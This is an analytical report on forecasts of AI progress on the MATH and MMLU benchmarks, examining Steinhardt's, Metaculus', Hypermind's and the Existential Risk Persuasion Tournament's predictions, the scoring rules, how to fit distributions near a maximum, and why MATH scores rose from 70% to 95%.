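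The largest entry in Steinhardt's later estimate, 8 points for better step-by-step reasoning, is a guess. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 solve MATH's training problems, kept the solutions with correct answers and trained the model on them once, only to teach it to write one step per line. Steinhardt suspected that this had also made it better at mathematics, because a similar procedure had raised another model's score on grade-school problems from 74% to 82%. OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4 for outsiders to check his breakdown. The entries also add up to 18 points, but the record had risen by 19.3.

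### Did progress slow down?

The slowdown assumption can be tested by extending each record to 30 June 2023 at its past rate, once in percentage points and once in log odds. The figures below were calculated for this report from the published scores and dates, and are not Steinhardt's. The MATH line runs through the 6.9% score from March 2021 and Minerva's 50.3%. The MMLU line runs through GPT-3's 43.9% from July 2020 and Chinchilla's 67.5% from 29 March 2022.

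| | Line in points | Line in log odds | Log odds, chance floor removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.2% | 88.0% | no floor to remove | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 85.1% | 81.1% | 83.7% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's own 85.1% for MATH is two points higher than the line in the table because he divided the rise by 15 months, but the actual interval was nearly 16.

The odds on MATH had grown from 0.074 to 1.012 in 482 days, a factor of 7.2 a year. Another year at that rate would bring them to 7.3, a score of 88%. On MMLU, the odds had grown from 0.78 to 2.08 in 615 days, and the same rate over the 458 days to the deadline would bring them to 4.3, a score of 81.1%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the MMLU odds had grown from 18.9/56.1 = 0.34 to 42.5/32.5 = 1.31, and would reach 3.59 by the deadline. The model would then be able to answer 78.2% of the questions without guessing,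 and its score would be 25 + 0.782 × 75, or 83.7%.

No scale gave good forecasts for both benchmarks. The line in percentage points came closest on each, but it overshot MATH by almost 14 points. It also cannot hold for long near the maximum, since it would have passed 100% in January 2024 on MATH and in July 2024 on MMLU. The log-odds line can never pass 100%, but it was too high on one benchmark and too low on the other, so no single correction would have fixed both forecasts.

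The line's starting point can affect the forecast more than the choice of scale. If the MMLU line starts from Gopher's 60.0% in December 2021 instead of GPT-3's score, the forecast in points rises from 85% to 98%, and the forecast in log odds from 81% to 89%. The log-odds scale reduces the effect of a short burst of progress but doesn't remove it. For MATH there was hardly a trend to extend. The published record stayed at 6.9% for almost 16 months and then jumped once, so the slope of the line mostly reflects how long it took a large laboratory to make and publish a serious attempt.

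Dividing the actual gains by the extrapolated ones shows how much progress slowed.

| | Share of the old pace, in points | Share of the old pace, in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 59% | 41% |
| MMLU | 108% | 154% |

Steinhardt's 60% for MATH was almost exact. His 75% for MMLU implied a slowdown, but progress there sped up slightly in points and considerably in log odds. If approaching the maximum had been the main cause of slowing, MMLU, with a record already at 67.5%, should have slowed more than MATH, at 50.3%. Instead, MATH slowed and MMLU sped up. A more likely reason for MATH's slowdown is that its past pace consisted of one exceptional jump, and an average year looks slow by comparison. MMLU's past pace came from several models over 20 months, so it was a better guide to future progress. This is an interpretation based on only two benchmarks, but it fits Steinhardt's reason for discounting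 MATH more heavily.

### Which scores counted

Under the rules for MATH, a model could write out its working and train on anything except the test set. These rules turned out to make a difference of nearly nine points to the MATH score. Steinhardt wrote them and would decide doubtful cases, and he admitted that it was a little awkward to forecast a question he would also resolve. For MMLU, Metaculus deferred to a public leaderboard if there was doubt.

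Lightman and colleagues had their version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each problem and compared three ways of choosing one. Majority voting scored 69.6%. A second model, trained on final answers alone to predict whether a solution was correct, raised the score to 72.4%. A third model was trained on individual steps that people had marked as right, wrong or unclear. It estimated the probability that each step was correct, multiplied these probabilities and chose the solution with the highest product. This method scored 78.2%.

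The researchers trained that third model on about 800,000 marked steps from solutions to 12,000 problems. MATH has only 7,500 training problems, so they took another 4,500 from the test set and measured their scores on the remaining 500. The model hadn't trained on those 500, so the 78.2% is a fair measure of its ability. But training on the other 4,500 broke the rule against using the test set, and Steinhardt used the majority-vote figure instead.

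The first item on his list was choosing better than a majority vote, which he could easily imagine adding 8 points. It added 8.6 points, but none of that gain counted.

Several of the conclusions above depend on this decision. With a MATH score of 78.2%, the gain in points would have been 85% of the old pace, so the discount of 60% would have looked too heavy. Hypermind's median would have been 14.1 points too low, an error about as large as its error on MMLU. Steinhardt's own forecast would still have looked reasonable, with the result at about his 64th percentile. Interpolating his forecast gives slightly more probability per point around 78% than around 70%, so the decision did not make his forecast look better.

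The small test also adds noise to the score. If the 500 problems are a random sample of the 5,000, the standard error of a 69.6% score is about two points. The same system might have scored from 66% to 73% on the full test set, which covers the 33rd to the 50th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The 500 problems later became a separate benchmark, on which Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4%.

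Steinhardt's question also left open whether models could use calculators. In August 2023, some weeks after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. When a reader mentioned the score in a comment on Steinhardt's review of his forecasts, someone who had helped collect the human scores on MATH replied that it would not count because calculators were not allowed. That person said the restriction came from an early 2022 comment on an older Metaculus question, Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and that Steinhardt might have omitted it from his own.

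The argument for the ban is that a program can make a competition problem trivial. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a short script can try every possibility, and the test then measures whether the system can set up a search. The competitions behind MATH forbid calculators, and the people who took the test in 2021 had none. The same commenter was content to allow calculators on MMLU, where many of the original exams allow them. Others replied that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a neural network could in principle contain the equivalent of one. The response was that exams ban tools but allow mental arithmetic, and that the same distinction can be made between a model and the software it calls.

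Both positions are reasonable, but they define different quantities. The 84.3% score would have been at about the 80th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, 14.7 points above the record that counted. A forecaster who leaves such a rule unclear has to spread her probability over both readings, even if she knows exactly what the systems can do.

The last Metaculus forecasts before resolution look like an example of this. The final quartiles for MATH were 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.5%, so forecasters gave less than a 25% chance to a score as low as the eventual result, 69.6%. Their median had moved away from that result since July 2022, when it was 74%. The most likely explanation is that many of them had seen the 78.2% score and expected it to count, though some of the forecasts may have been older than the paper. If the only remaining doubt was whether Steinhardt would accept the higher score, a good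 forecast would have had one narrow peak at 69.6%, another at 78.2% and little in between.

MMLU had no such dispute. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the final quartiles were 85.6%, 86.6% and 87.9%, close to the 86.4% that OpenAI had published for GPT-4 in March 2023. Even so, interpolation puts about 45% of the probability below GPT-4's score. If everyone accepted that score as eligible, this probability was on results that were no longer possible. A smooth curve puts some probability on such results whenever the most likely outcome is that no higher score appears before the deadline.

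Metaculus also scores the crowd against a flat distribution, averaging the score over the life of the question. A forecast that does no better than the flat distribution scores zero. The crowd scored 49.4 on MMLU and 7.1 on MATH, although its July 2022 medians had been about equally far from the two results. During the year, forecasters moved closer to the MMLU result after GPT-4's score was published, but on MATH they moved towards a score that Steinhardt did not accept.

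## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: distributions pressed against the maximum

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI could persuade one another. Participants also forecast nearer-term outcomes, including the record scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024 and 2030. These forecasts extended about two years or more, compared with one year for Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts, and that was enough time for the records to come close to the maximum.

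*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. Superforecasters are people who forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The experts came from several fields, and "domain experts" are those who specialise in the subject of a given question. Few specialised in AI, and only nine AI experts gave a date for the arrival of advanced AI, compared with more than 30 superforecasters. If similarly few AI experts answered the questions on MATH and MMLU, one or two people could have noticeably moved the domain experts' figures.

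According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. People who wrote good arguments for their forecasts won prizes, and everyone could revise until 31 October. For uncertain quantities, participants gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three percentiles show how wide a forecast is but give little information about its shape, which matters a good deal near a maximum.

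### Before and after Minerva

Participants typically made their first-stage forecasts in July 2022 and their final ones in October. Minerva had come out on 30 June, so some knew about it in the first stage and others apparently didn't.

In that first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was 55%. To give this forecast, someone who knew that the record was already 50.3% would have had to be 95% sure that it would rise by less than five points in about two years. Most of them were much more likely to have been working from the old record of 6.9%. Their forecast also looks ordinary for 2021, when the Hypermind crowd's median for June 2025 was 52%. Steinhardt acknowledged that the superforecasters might have run out of time, but he took the 55% as a sign of poor intuitions about the pace of progress.

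The AI experts' first-stage forecasts for MATH were much higher than the superforecasters'. The experts may have understood the field better, or they may have read about Minerva in time. We can't tell from the first stage how much their expertise helped, because a superforecaster who had read one press release about Minerva would probably have closed much of the gap.

By October the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecast considerably. One participant cited the failure of the Hypermind forecasts as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters still finished lower than the AI experts, whose final forecast for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%.

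Discussion didn't always raise forecasts. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence considered this far too low and expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader who checked the tournament's report, the experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and came down after the debate. The cost of a training run has no maximum, so a ceiling can't explain those low forecasts.

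### Fitting a curve between two bounds

In October 2022, the MATH record was 50.3%, so the 2024 record had to be between 50.3% and 100%. The experts' median forecast was 80%, which is 29.7 points above the minimum and 20 points below the maximum. Their 95th percentile was 95%, only 5 points below the maximum. Suppose a forecaster agrees with the experts' median and 95th percentile and wants a full probability distribution.

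An ordinary bell curve, symmetric in percentage points, is the simplest choice. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median. Here that distance is 15 points, so the standard deviation is 15/1.645, or 9.1 points. A score of 100% is then 2.19 standard deviations above the median, and the curve puts 1.4% of its probability on scores above 100%. The forecaster could fix this by cutting off that part and spreading its probability over the rest, but that would lower the 95th percentile from 95% to 93.9%, and she would have to widen the curve to bring it back to 95%.

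A bell curve on the log-odds scale can't pass 100%. The odds of a correct answer are 4 at the median score of 80% and 19 at the 95th percentile score of 95%, a factor of 4.75. Because the curve is symmetric on this scale, the 5th percentile must have odds of 4/4.75, or 0.84, which is a score of 45.7%. The curve therefore puts 7.3% of its probability below the existing record, even though the record can't fall.

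To respect both bounds, the forecaster can replace the odds with the distance above the record divided by the distance below the maximum:

(x − 50.3) / (100 − x)

This ratio is zero at the record and grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. It is 29.7/20, or 1.485, at the median and 44.7/5, or 8.94, at the 95th percentile, which is 6.02 times as large. For a curve that is symmetric in the logarithm of the ratio, the ratio at the 5th percentile is 1.485/6.02, or 0.247, which corresponds to a score of 60.1%.

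| | Bell curve in points | Bell curve on the odds scale | Curve with both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 65.0% | 45.7% | 60.1% |
| 25th percentile | 73.8% | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| Median | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 75th percentile | 86.2% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| 95th percentile | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Probability below the record of 50.3% | 0.06% | 7.3% | 0 |
| Probability above 97.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
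| Probability above 100% | 1.4% | 0 | 0 |

The three curves agree on the median and the 95th percentile, but their 5th percentiles differ by up to 19 points. A forecast can therefore look sensible at the top of its interval and still be poor at the bottom. The curve with both bounds is also lopsided, peaking near 86%, above its median, because half of its probability must fit into the 20 points below the maximum.

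This curve still gives no probability to the record staying at exactly 50.3%. A forecaster who sees a 3% chance of that can assign 3% to that score and refit the curve so that the median and the 95th percentile stay the same. The 5th percentile then falls from 60.1% to 57.6%.

As the record rises, forecasts have less room below the maximum. When Metaculus closed its question on the best MATH score by 2025, the quartiles shown on Barnett's page were 92.9%, 95.1% and 97.2%. A symmetric bell curve with about those quartiles would put 6% of its probability above 100%, four times as much as the curve fitted to the experts' forecast. Metaculus also had a forecast for a later date, with quartiles of 94.7%, 97.2% and 98.8%. Its lower quartile is 2.5 points from the median and its upper quartile only 1.6, so it is skewed downwards, whereas a good MATH forecast in 2021 needed a long upper tail. The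 best score can't fall below the existing record, so if the record was already 94.8%, the score at which Barnett's question resolved, about a quarter of the later forecast was on impossible results.

### Two and a half points in the tail

Steinhardt had made his own forecast of the 2024 MATH record around the same time. His median was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%.

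The gap of only 2.5 points about doubles the odds of a correct answer, so Steinhardt's range allowed for a much better system than the experts' range did. He attributed the difference to his practice at calibration, since most new forecasters make such intervals too narrow.

The best MATH score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's question. The table shows what the two forecasts imply about that result if a curve bounded at both ends passes through each forecaster's median and 95th percentile.

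| | AI experts | Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 80% | 80.7% |
| 95th percentile | 95% | 97.5% |
| 5th percentile of the fitted curve | 60.1% | 56.1% |
| Peak of the fitted curve | about 86% | about 96% |
| Chance of 94.8% or more | 5.4% | 13.1% |

Steinhardt's curve assigns more than twice as much probability as the experts' curve to a score at least as high as the actual result. Almost all of the difference comes from his curve's wider upper tail. Moving the experts' curve up to his median of 80.7% without widening it would raise their probability only from 5.4% to 6.0%.

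Steinhardt's wider curve would have earned a slightly better log score, by 0.33, but a worse one, by 0.27, if the record had been 85%. The extra width was a fair bet, and one result can't show that it was right. The peak near 96% also comes from the fitting method, and Steinhardt never said that 96% was the most likely score. Still, wide uncertainty about ability does tend to concentrate a forecast just below the maximum, because very different levels of ability all produce scores in the high nineties.

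In August 2023, before anyone knew the results, Steinhardt checked how much probability Metaculus gave to scores above each of the tournament's 95th percentiles. Metaculus had about a year of extra evidence by then. A good 95th percentile should leave 5% of the probability above it.

| Chance, according to Metaculus, that the 2024 record would exceed the 95th percentile | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
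| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | no forecast compared |

By then, Metaculus' median forecast for MMLU had reached the highest score that the superforecasters had seriously considered. This check compares forecasts with a later forecast, which could itself have been wrong, and the record score on MATH was 0.2 points below the experts' 95th percentile. But the check does help to distinguish medians that were too low from distributions that were too narrow. The experts had left less room between their median and their 95th percentile than the superforecasters had, but they still did better because their medians were higher. The superforecasters' main problem was therefore that their medians were too low, and only widening their distributions would have been a poor way to fix it.

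### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how participants did and reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results. These were results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of answering questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

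| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every one of these results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

A forecast on a continuous scale gives almost no probability to any exact score, so the benchmark percentages must refer to a range of scores, which the institute's summary does not define. The natural reading is that they give the probability of a record at least as high as the actual one. But then the experts' 21.4% on MATH is hard to reconcile with their percentiles, because the curve fitted to those percentiles gives only a 5.4% probability to a score of 94.8% or more.

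One possible explanation is that the institute averaged the individual experts' probabilities. Suppose four experts each give a high score a 3% chance and a fifth gives it 60%. Their average is 14.4%, while a curve drawn through the group's median percentiles would show close to 3%. With so few AI experts, one optimist could make that much difference. The tournament may also have counted a lower score than Metaculus did, because of an earlier deadline or different rules. On the fitted curve, 21.4% corresponds to a record of about 89%.

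If the percentages are upper-tail probabilities, the three benchmark results fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' distributions and the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts'. All six are inside a 90% interval. The experts' forecasts hardly failed, and both groups' forecasts were much less wrong than those from 2021, when the MATH and MMLU results both landed far out in the tail.

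All six are also above the median. For a well-calibrated forecaster, three independent results would all land above her median one time in eight, and all at or above her 80th percentile about one time in 125. These results were not independent, so the evidence that superforecasters set their medians too low is weaker than the one-in-125 figure suggests. It does agree with Steinhardt's 2023 check.

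The evidence from QuALITY is less consistent than that from the other benchmarks. The institute lists it among the benchmarks where scores came out significantly higher than anticipated. But on a Metaculus question about the harder part of the test, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), which ran until January 2025, the crowd forecast was 80.6 and the result was 69.7. The two groups of forecasters may have had different expectations, or the questions may have used different parts of the test or ways of scoring it. Either way, QuALITY is poor evidence that forecasters in general underestimated scores.

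The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. The superforecasters had given it about a 1 in 43 chance and the experts 1 in 12. Participants were forecasting the year an AI system would win gold, so their error was not limited by a maximum score, as it was on MATH. The same misjudgment of how fast AI would improve at mathematics can therefore produce forecasts that look fairly good on MATH and bad on the Olympiad.

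The size of the MATH error also depends on the scale. The experts' median was 14.8 points below the 94.8% that Metaculus recorded, compared with 37.6 points for the Hypermind forecast of 2022. The error shrank by about 60% in points but by only 22% in log odds, from a factor of 7.0 in the odds to a factor of 4.6. Part of the apparent improvement arose because a forecast of 80% can be at most 20 points too low. However, the experts were forecasting about two years ahead instead of one, which makes their smaller error more impressive.

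### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Experts had an advantage on AI, but across all the tournament's resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between them. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

The climate technology forecasts show why the AI results may be weaker evidence of expertise than they seem. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in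 both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field would produce this pattern even without special insight into benchmarks.

The institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly and steadily.

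MATH was neither. A forecast of no change, 50.3%, would have been off by 44.5 points at the end of 2024, three times the error of the experts' median forecast. A straight line through the first two MATH records, extended to that date, would have given 133% if drawn in percentage points and 99.3% if drawn in log odds.

That last forecast is only 4.5 percentage points too high, much closer than the experts' median. But it is further off in odds: the line's odds were too high by a factor of 7.9, while the experts' were too low by a factor of 4.6. The line predicted a score of 99.3%, or about one mistake in 145 problems, and the actual score was 94.8%, or about one in 19. Whether extrapolation beat the AI experts on MATH therefore depends on whether error is measured in percentage points or odds. The institute's result for all 38 questions doesn't show which was closer on this one.

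## MATH from 70% to 95%: whether the remaining problems were harder

The MATH record rose from 69.6% in June 2023 to 94.8% by the end of 2024, even though the remaining problems were harder. AI systems usually solve a benchmark's easy problems first, so each further point should take more progress than the last. To predict whether the record will slow down, a forecaster also needs to know how much harder the remaining problems are and how fast the systems are improving.

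### How the mix of items sets the pace

A simple model gives each AI system a number for its ability and each item a number for its difficulty. The chance that the system solves the item is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

and the benchmark score is the average of this chance over all items. Psychologists call the formula the Rasch model and use it to analyse exams. A system has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of solving any item by e, or about 2.7, so the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

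Suppose a system's ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit a year, and we test it on two invented benchmarks. One has equal numbers of items at difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the other has half its items at −2 and half at 4. At the start, the system's chances of answering correctly on the five groups in the evenly spread benchmark are 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%, which average 50%. A year later they are 95%, 88%, 73%, 50% and 27%, which average 67%.

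| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread items | 50% | 67% | 81% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| Half easy, half hard | 45% | 50% | 55% | 63% | 75% | 87% |

Ability rises at the same steady rate on both benchmarks, but progress slows from 17 points a year to 2 on the evenly spread one and speeds up from 5 points a year to 12 on the divided one. Models solve the easy items first on both, so a forecaster can't tell from that alone whether to expect a slowdown.

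How fast the score rises depends on how many items the system has a roughly even chance of solving. If its chance of solving an item is p, a small rise in ability increases that chance at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when p is 50%, but less than 0.05 when p is 5% or 95%. In year 1, the system solves 95% of the easy items and 5% of the hard ones on the divided benchmark, so extra ability adds little to the score. By year 4 it solves half of the hard items, and the score rises quickly. A straight line through scores of 45%, 50% and 55% would predict 70% for year 5, when the score is actually 87%. Lowering the forecast to allow for a slowdown would make the error larger.

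On the odds scale, progress speeds up even on the evenly spread benchmark. The odds of a correct answer grow by factors of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5 in the first four years. If all items were equally hard, the odds would grow by a factor of 2.7 every year. Differences in difficulty between items slow this growth in the middle of the scale. Near the top, where the system's ability is well above every item's difficulty, the share of wrong answers shrinks by a factor of nearly 2.7 a year. In this model, growth in the odds slows near the maximum only if ability rises more slowly or a group of much harder items remains.

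### MATH scores by level

MATH's five levels roughly show how much its problems vary in difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues took the levels from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while problems from the AIME, an invitational exam for strong high-school students, are level 5.

These ratings describe difficulty for people, and early models' scores across subjects hardly followed them. The GPT-2 model that held the record in 2021 scored 8.3% on prealgebra and 8.8% on precalculus, which people generally find harder. GPT-4 later scored 71.6% on prealgebra and 26.7% on precalculus. A forecaster in 2021 therefore couldn't have learned from subject scores which problems would be hard for later models, and would have had to look at the problems themselves.

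*Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives GPT-4's scores by level on the same 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues used. In the plain version, the prompt included eight solved examples, and GPT-4 reasoned step by step. In the paper's own method, one copy of GPT-4 proposes a step, another checks it, and a third determines when to give the answer. Another version also runs Python code to check the steps.

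| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 43 | 90 | 105 | 128 | 134 | 500 |
| GPT-4, plain | 79% | 72% | 63% | 38% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-4 with checking and code | 91% | 90% | 82% | 66% | 52% | 72% |
| Item model's prediction for checking and code | 93% | 90% | 85% | 67% | 49% | 72% |

The problem counts are calculated from the percentages. For the prediction in the last row, all problems at a level have the same difficulty, calculated from GPT-4's plain score. Ability then rises by 1.2 units, enough to match the overall score of 72%. The prediction for each level is within about 3 points of the real score. A single ability scale describes the improvement well, even though it came from a new method and a programming tool.

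The slowdown argument is partly right. GPT-4 with checking and code scored 72%. Of the 139 problems it missed, 107 were at levels 4 and 5, which make up only about half of the sample. If ability rose one unit at a time from the plain version's 49%, the model predicts scores of 69%, 84%, 93% and 97%. MATH therefore looks much more like the evenly spread benchmark than the divided one, and gains in points should shrink.

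But later models could solve most problems at level 5, the hardest level. GPT-4's odds of solving a level 1 problem were 13 times its odds at level 5, a gap of 2.6 units of ability. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 279 level 5 problems. GPT-4o, a later general model from OpenAI, scored 67.0%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 94.3%. GPT-4 had scored 22.4% at level 5, so o1-mini's odds were 57 times as high. That is a rise of 4.0 units, considerably more than the whole gap between the easiest and hardest levels.

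The estimate in units is rough because problems within a level also differ in difficulty and the two research groups used different samples and instructions. The item model also fits GPT-4o less well. Under the model, GPT-4o's 67.0% at level 5 implies about 84% on MATH as a whole, but *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) measured 77.5%.

MATH also covers only a narrow range of the difficulty found in competition mathematics. *Omni-MATH* (2024) rates problems on a scale from 1 to 10 and puts MATH at about level 2. GPT-4o solved 88% of Omni-MATH's level 1 problems, 71% at level 2, 33% at level 4 and between 12% and 23% at levels 6 to 10. A benchmark with such a wide range of difficulty should take much longer than MATH did to go from 50% to 95%.

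One person had bet against rapid AI progress, and one of the bet's milestones was a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator. After Minerva scored 50.3%, they wrote in *A model/ensemble of models will achieve >90% on the MATH dataset* that they wanted to see scores on the hardest problems before deciding how impressive the result was. They then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many required only routine calculation. Until then they had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, had written that applying standard school methods directly would not solve most of the problems.

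The bettor lowered their estimated chance of winning to about 50% by 2026 and 25% by 2030, but concluded mainly that MATH was easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. Someone on the other side of the bet replied that if MATH had been easy all along, existing models already had abilities that nobody had drawn out, which was itself a reason to expect faster progress. Both explanations lead to the same correction to a forecast of the MATH score, but to different expectations for a harder benchmark.

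### Right answers that lost the vote

Minerva's results had already suggested that many unsolved problems were within reach. The version with 62 billion parameters scored 27.6% with one attempt per problem and 43.4% when it took the most common answer from 256 attempts. Yet at least one of the 256 attempts reached the right answer on 84.5% of the problems, though sometimes by luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems where a single attempt was right but the most common answer was wrong, and estimated that the reasoning was wrong in 30% of them. They used this estimate to arrive at the figure of at least 68% that Steinhardt used in his forecast.

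Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of giving the right answer and a 20% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. In 256 attempts, the right answer appears about 13 times and the wrong one about 51 times, so voting selects the wrong answer, and more attempts won't help. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that voting reached 97% of its eventual score with 64 attempts, while the share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing.

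One success in 256 attempts is a low standard, though. A system with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once 92% of the time, and in the item model such a problem is 4.6 units above the system's ability. Minerva's attempts show that few of the problems were impossible for it, but not that systems would soon solve all of them.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version solved and the 8-billion-parameter version did not. The smaller model had reasoned wrongly in 82 cases, calculated wrongly in 70 and misunderstood the question in 22. These 201 aren't typical of all Minerva's failures, since a somewhat larger model could already solve them, but about a third were calculation errors, which a computer program can avoid. In the same comparison, the smaller model solved only 15 problems that the larger one got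 wrong, which fits the assumption that models find roughly the same problems hard.

### How the score rose

*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, August 2023) reported that GPT-4 alone scored 42.2% on MATH. A version that could write and run code scored 69.7%, almost exactly the official record.

Part of the gain came from running code repeatedly. When Zhou and colleagues let the model use a single block of code, it scored 6.9 points higher than with none. It did better still with no limit on code, because it then wrote short programs between reasoning steps and changed its approach when a program failed or gave an implausible result. Accuracy rose as the model used more code at all five difficulty levels, most clearly at the harder ones.

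The researchers then told the model to check each answer with more code and to try again if the check failed. They had it solve each problem several times and took a weighted vote, giving the most weight to answers that passed the check, less to those with an unclear result, and the least to those that failed. This raised the score to 84.3%. Code removed calculation errors and the checks helped to pick the right answer, so the method used both opportunities for improvement visible in Minerva's mistakes.

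| Period | System | Score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2023 | Specially trained GPT-4 | 69.6% | Vote over 1,860 solutions |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 with code | 69.7% | Programs for calculation |
| August 2023 | GPT-4 with code, checks and a weighted vote | 84.3% | Better choice among answers |
| By July 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | Better general model |
| By July 2024 | GPT-4o | 77.5% | Better general model |
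| By the end of 2024 | Final record | 94.8% | Probably long chains of reasoning |

The 84.3% doesn't count if the rules forbid calculators. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* tested the two general models from 2024 without calculators, and the table uses its figures. The models reasoned step by step without first seeing solved examples. GPT-4 Turbo beat the official record from the previous June, and its odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times those of the original GPT-4.

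The last jump probably came partly from models that, like o1-mini, reason at length before they answer. Huang and colleagues wrote that such models had passed 90% on the full MATH benchmark, citing OpenAI's 2024 work among others. But general models also came close to the top without long reasoning. On the 279 level 5 problems, Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 77.8%, the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.2%, and the reasoning version of 2.0 Flash scored 92.5%.

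The official record stood at 69.6% in June 2023 and rose by 16.7 points a year through the end of 2024, slightly less than the 19.3 points of the previous year. The odds of a correct answer grew faster than before, by a factor of 4.0 a year compared with 2.3 in the previous year.

This comparison changes if we include the 78.2% that Lightman and colleagues had reached with a better way of choosing answers, which Steinhardt excluded. The odds would then have grown by a factor of 3.5 in the year to June 2023 and by a factor of 2.9 a year afterwards, while the gain in points would have fallen from 27.9 a year to 11.0. On that reading, growth in the odds slowed mildly, and most of the apparent slowdown in points came from the percentage scale.

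### Early and late forecasts for 2025

Barnett opened his Metaculus question about the best MATH score by 2025 on 13 December 2021, when the record was 6.9%. The question closed on 1 January 2025 with a median forecast of 95.1% from 76 people, 0.3 points above the result. The median had been 94.2% when 73 people had taken part. The accuracy of the final median is weak evidence of foresight, because forecasters could revise their answers until the last day and reasoning models had passed 90% by then.

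Forecasts for specific dates are more useful. Hypermind's 2021 forecasters and the Metaculus crowd of July 2022 predicted the record for each June, so the table uses the midpoint between their medians for June 2024 and June 2025. The last column gives the ratio of actual to forecast odds.

| Forecast | Date made | Median for about the end of 2024 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | September 2021 | 41.5% | 26 |
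| Metaculus, yearly records | July 2022 | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | October 2022 | 80% | 4.6 |
| Barnett's question | At the close | 95.1% | 0.9 |

The largest improvement came between September 2021 and July 2022, after Minerva had raised the record by more than 43 points. Forecasters who knew about Minerva still underestimated scores about two and a half years ahead by 9 to 15 points.

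The Metaculus crowd's error came from the later part of its forecast. In July 2022, its medians were 74% for June 2023, 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The first was 4 points too high, so the crowd did not underestimate early progress. But it expected the odds to grow by a factor of 1.7 in the second year and 1.5 in the third, and they grew about twice as fast or more, whether or not Lightman's better method counts. It was reasonable to expect smaller gains in points, but the crowd was wrong to expect growth in the odds to slow so sharply as well.

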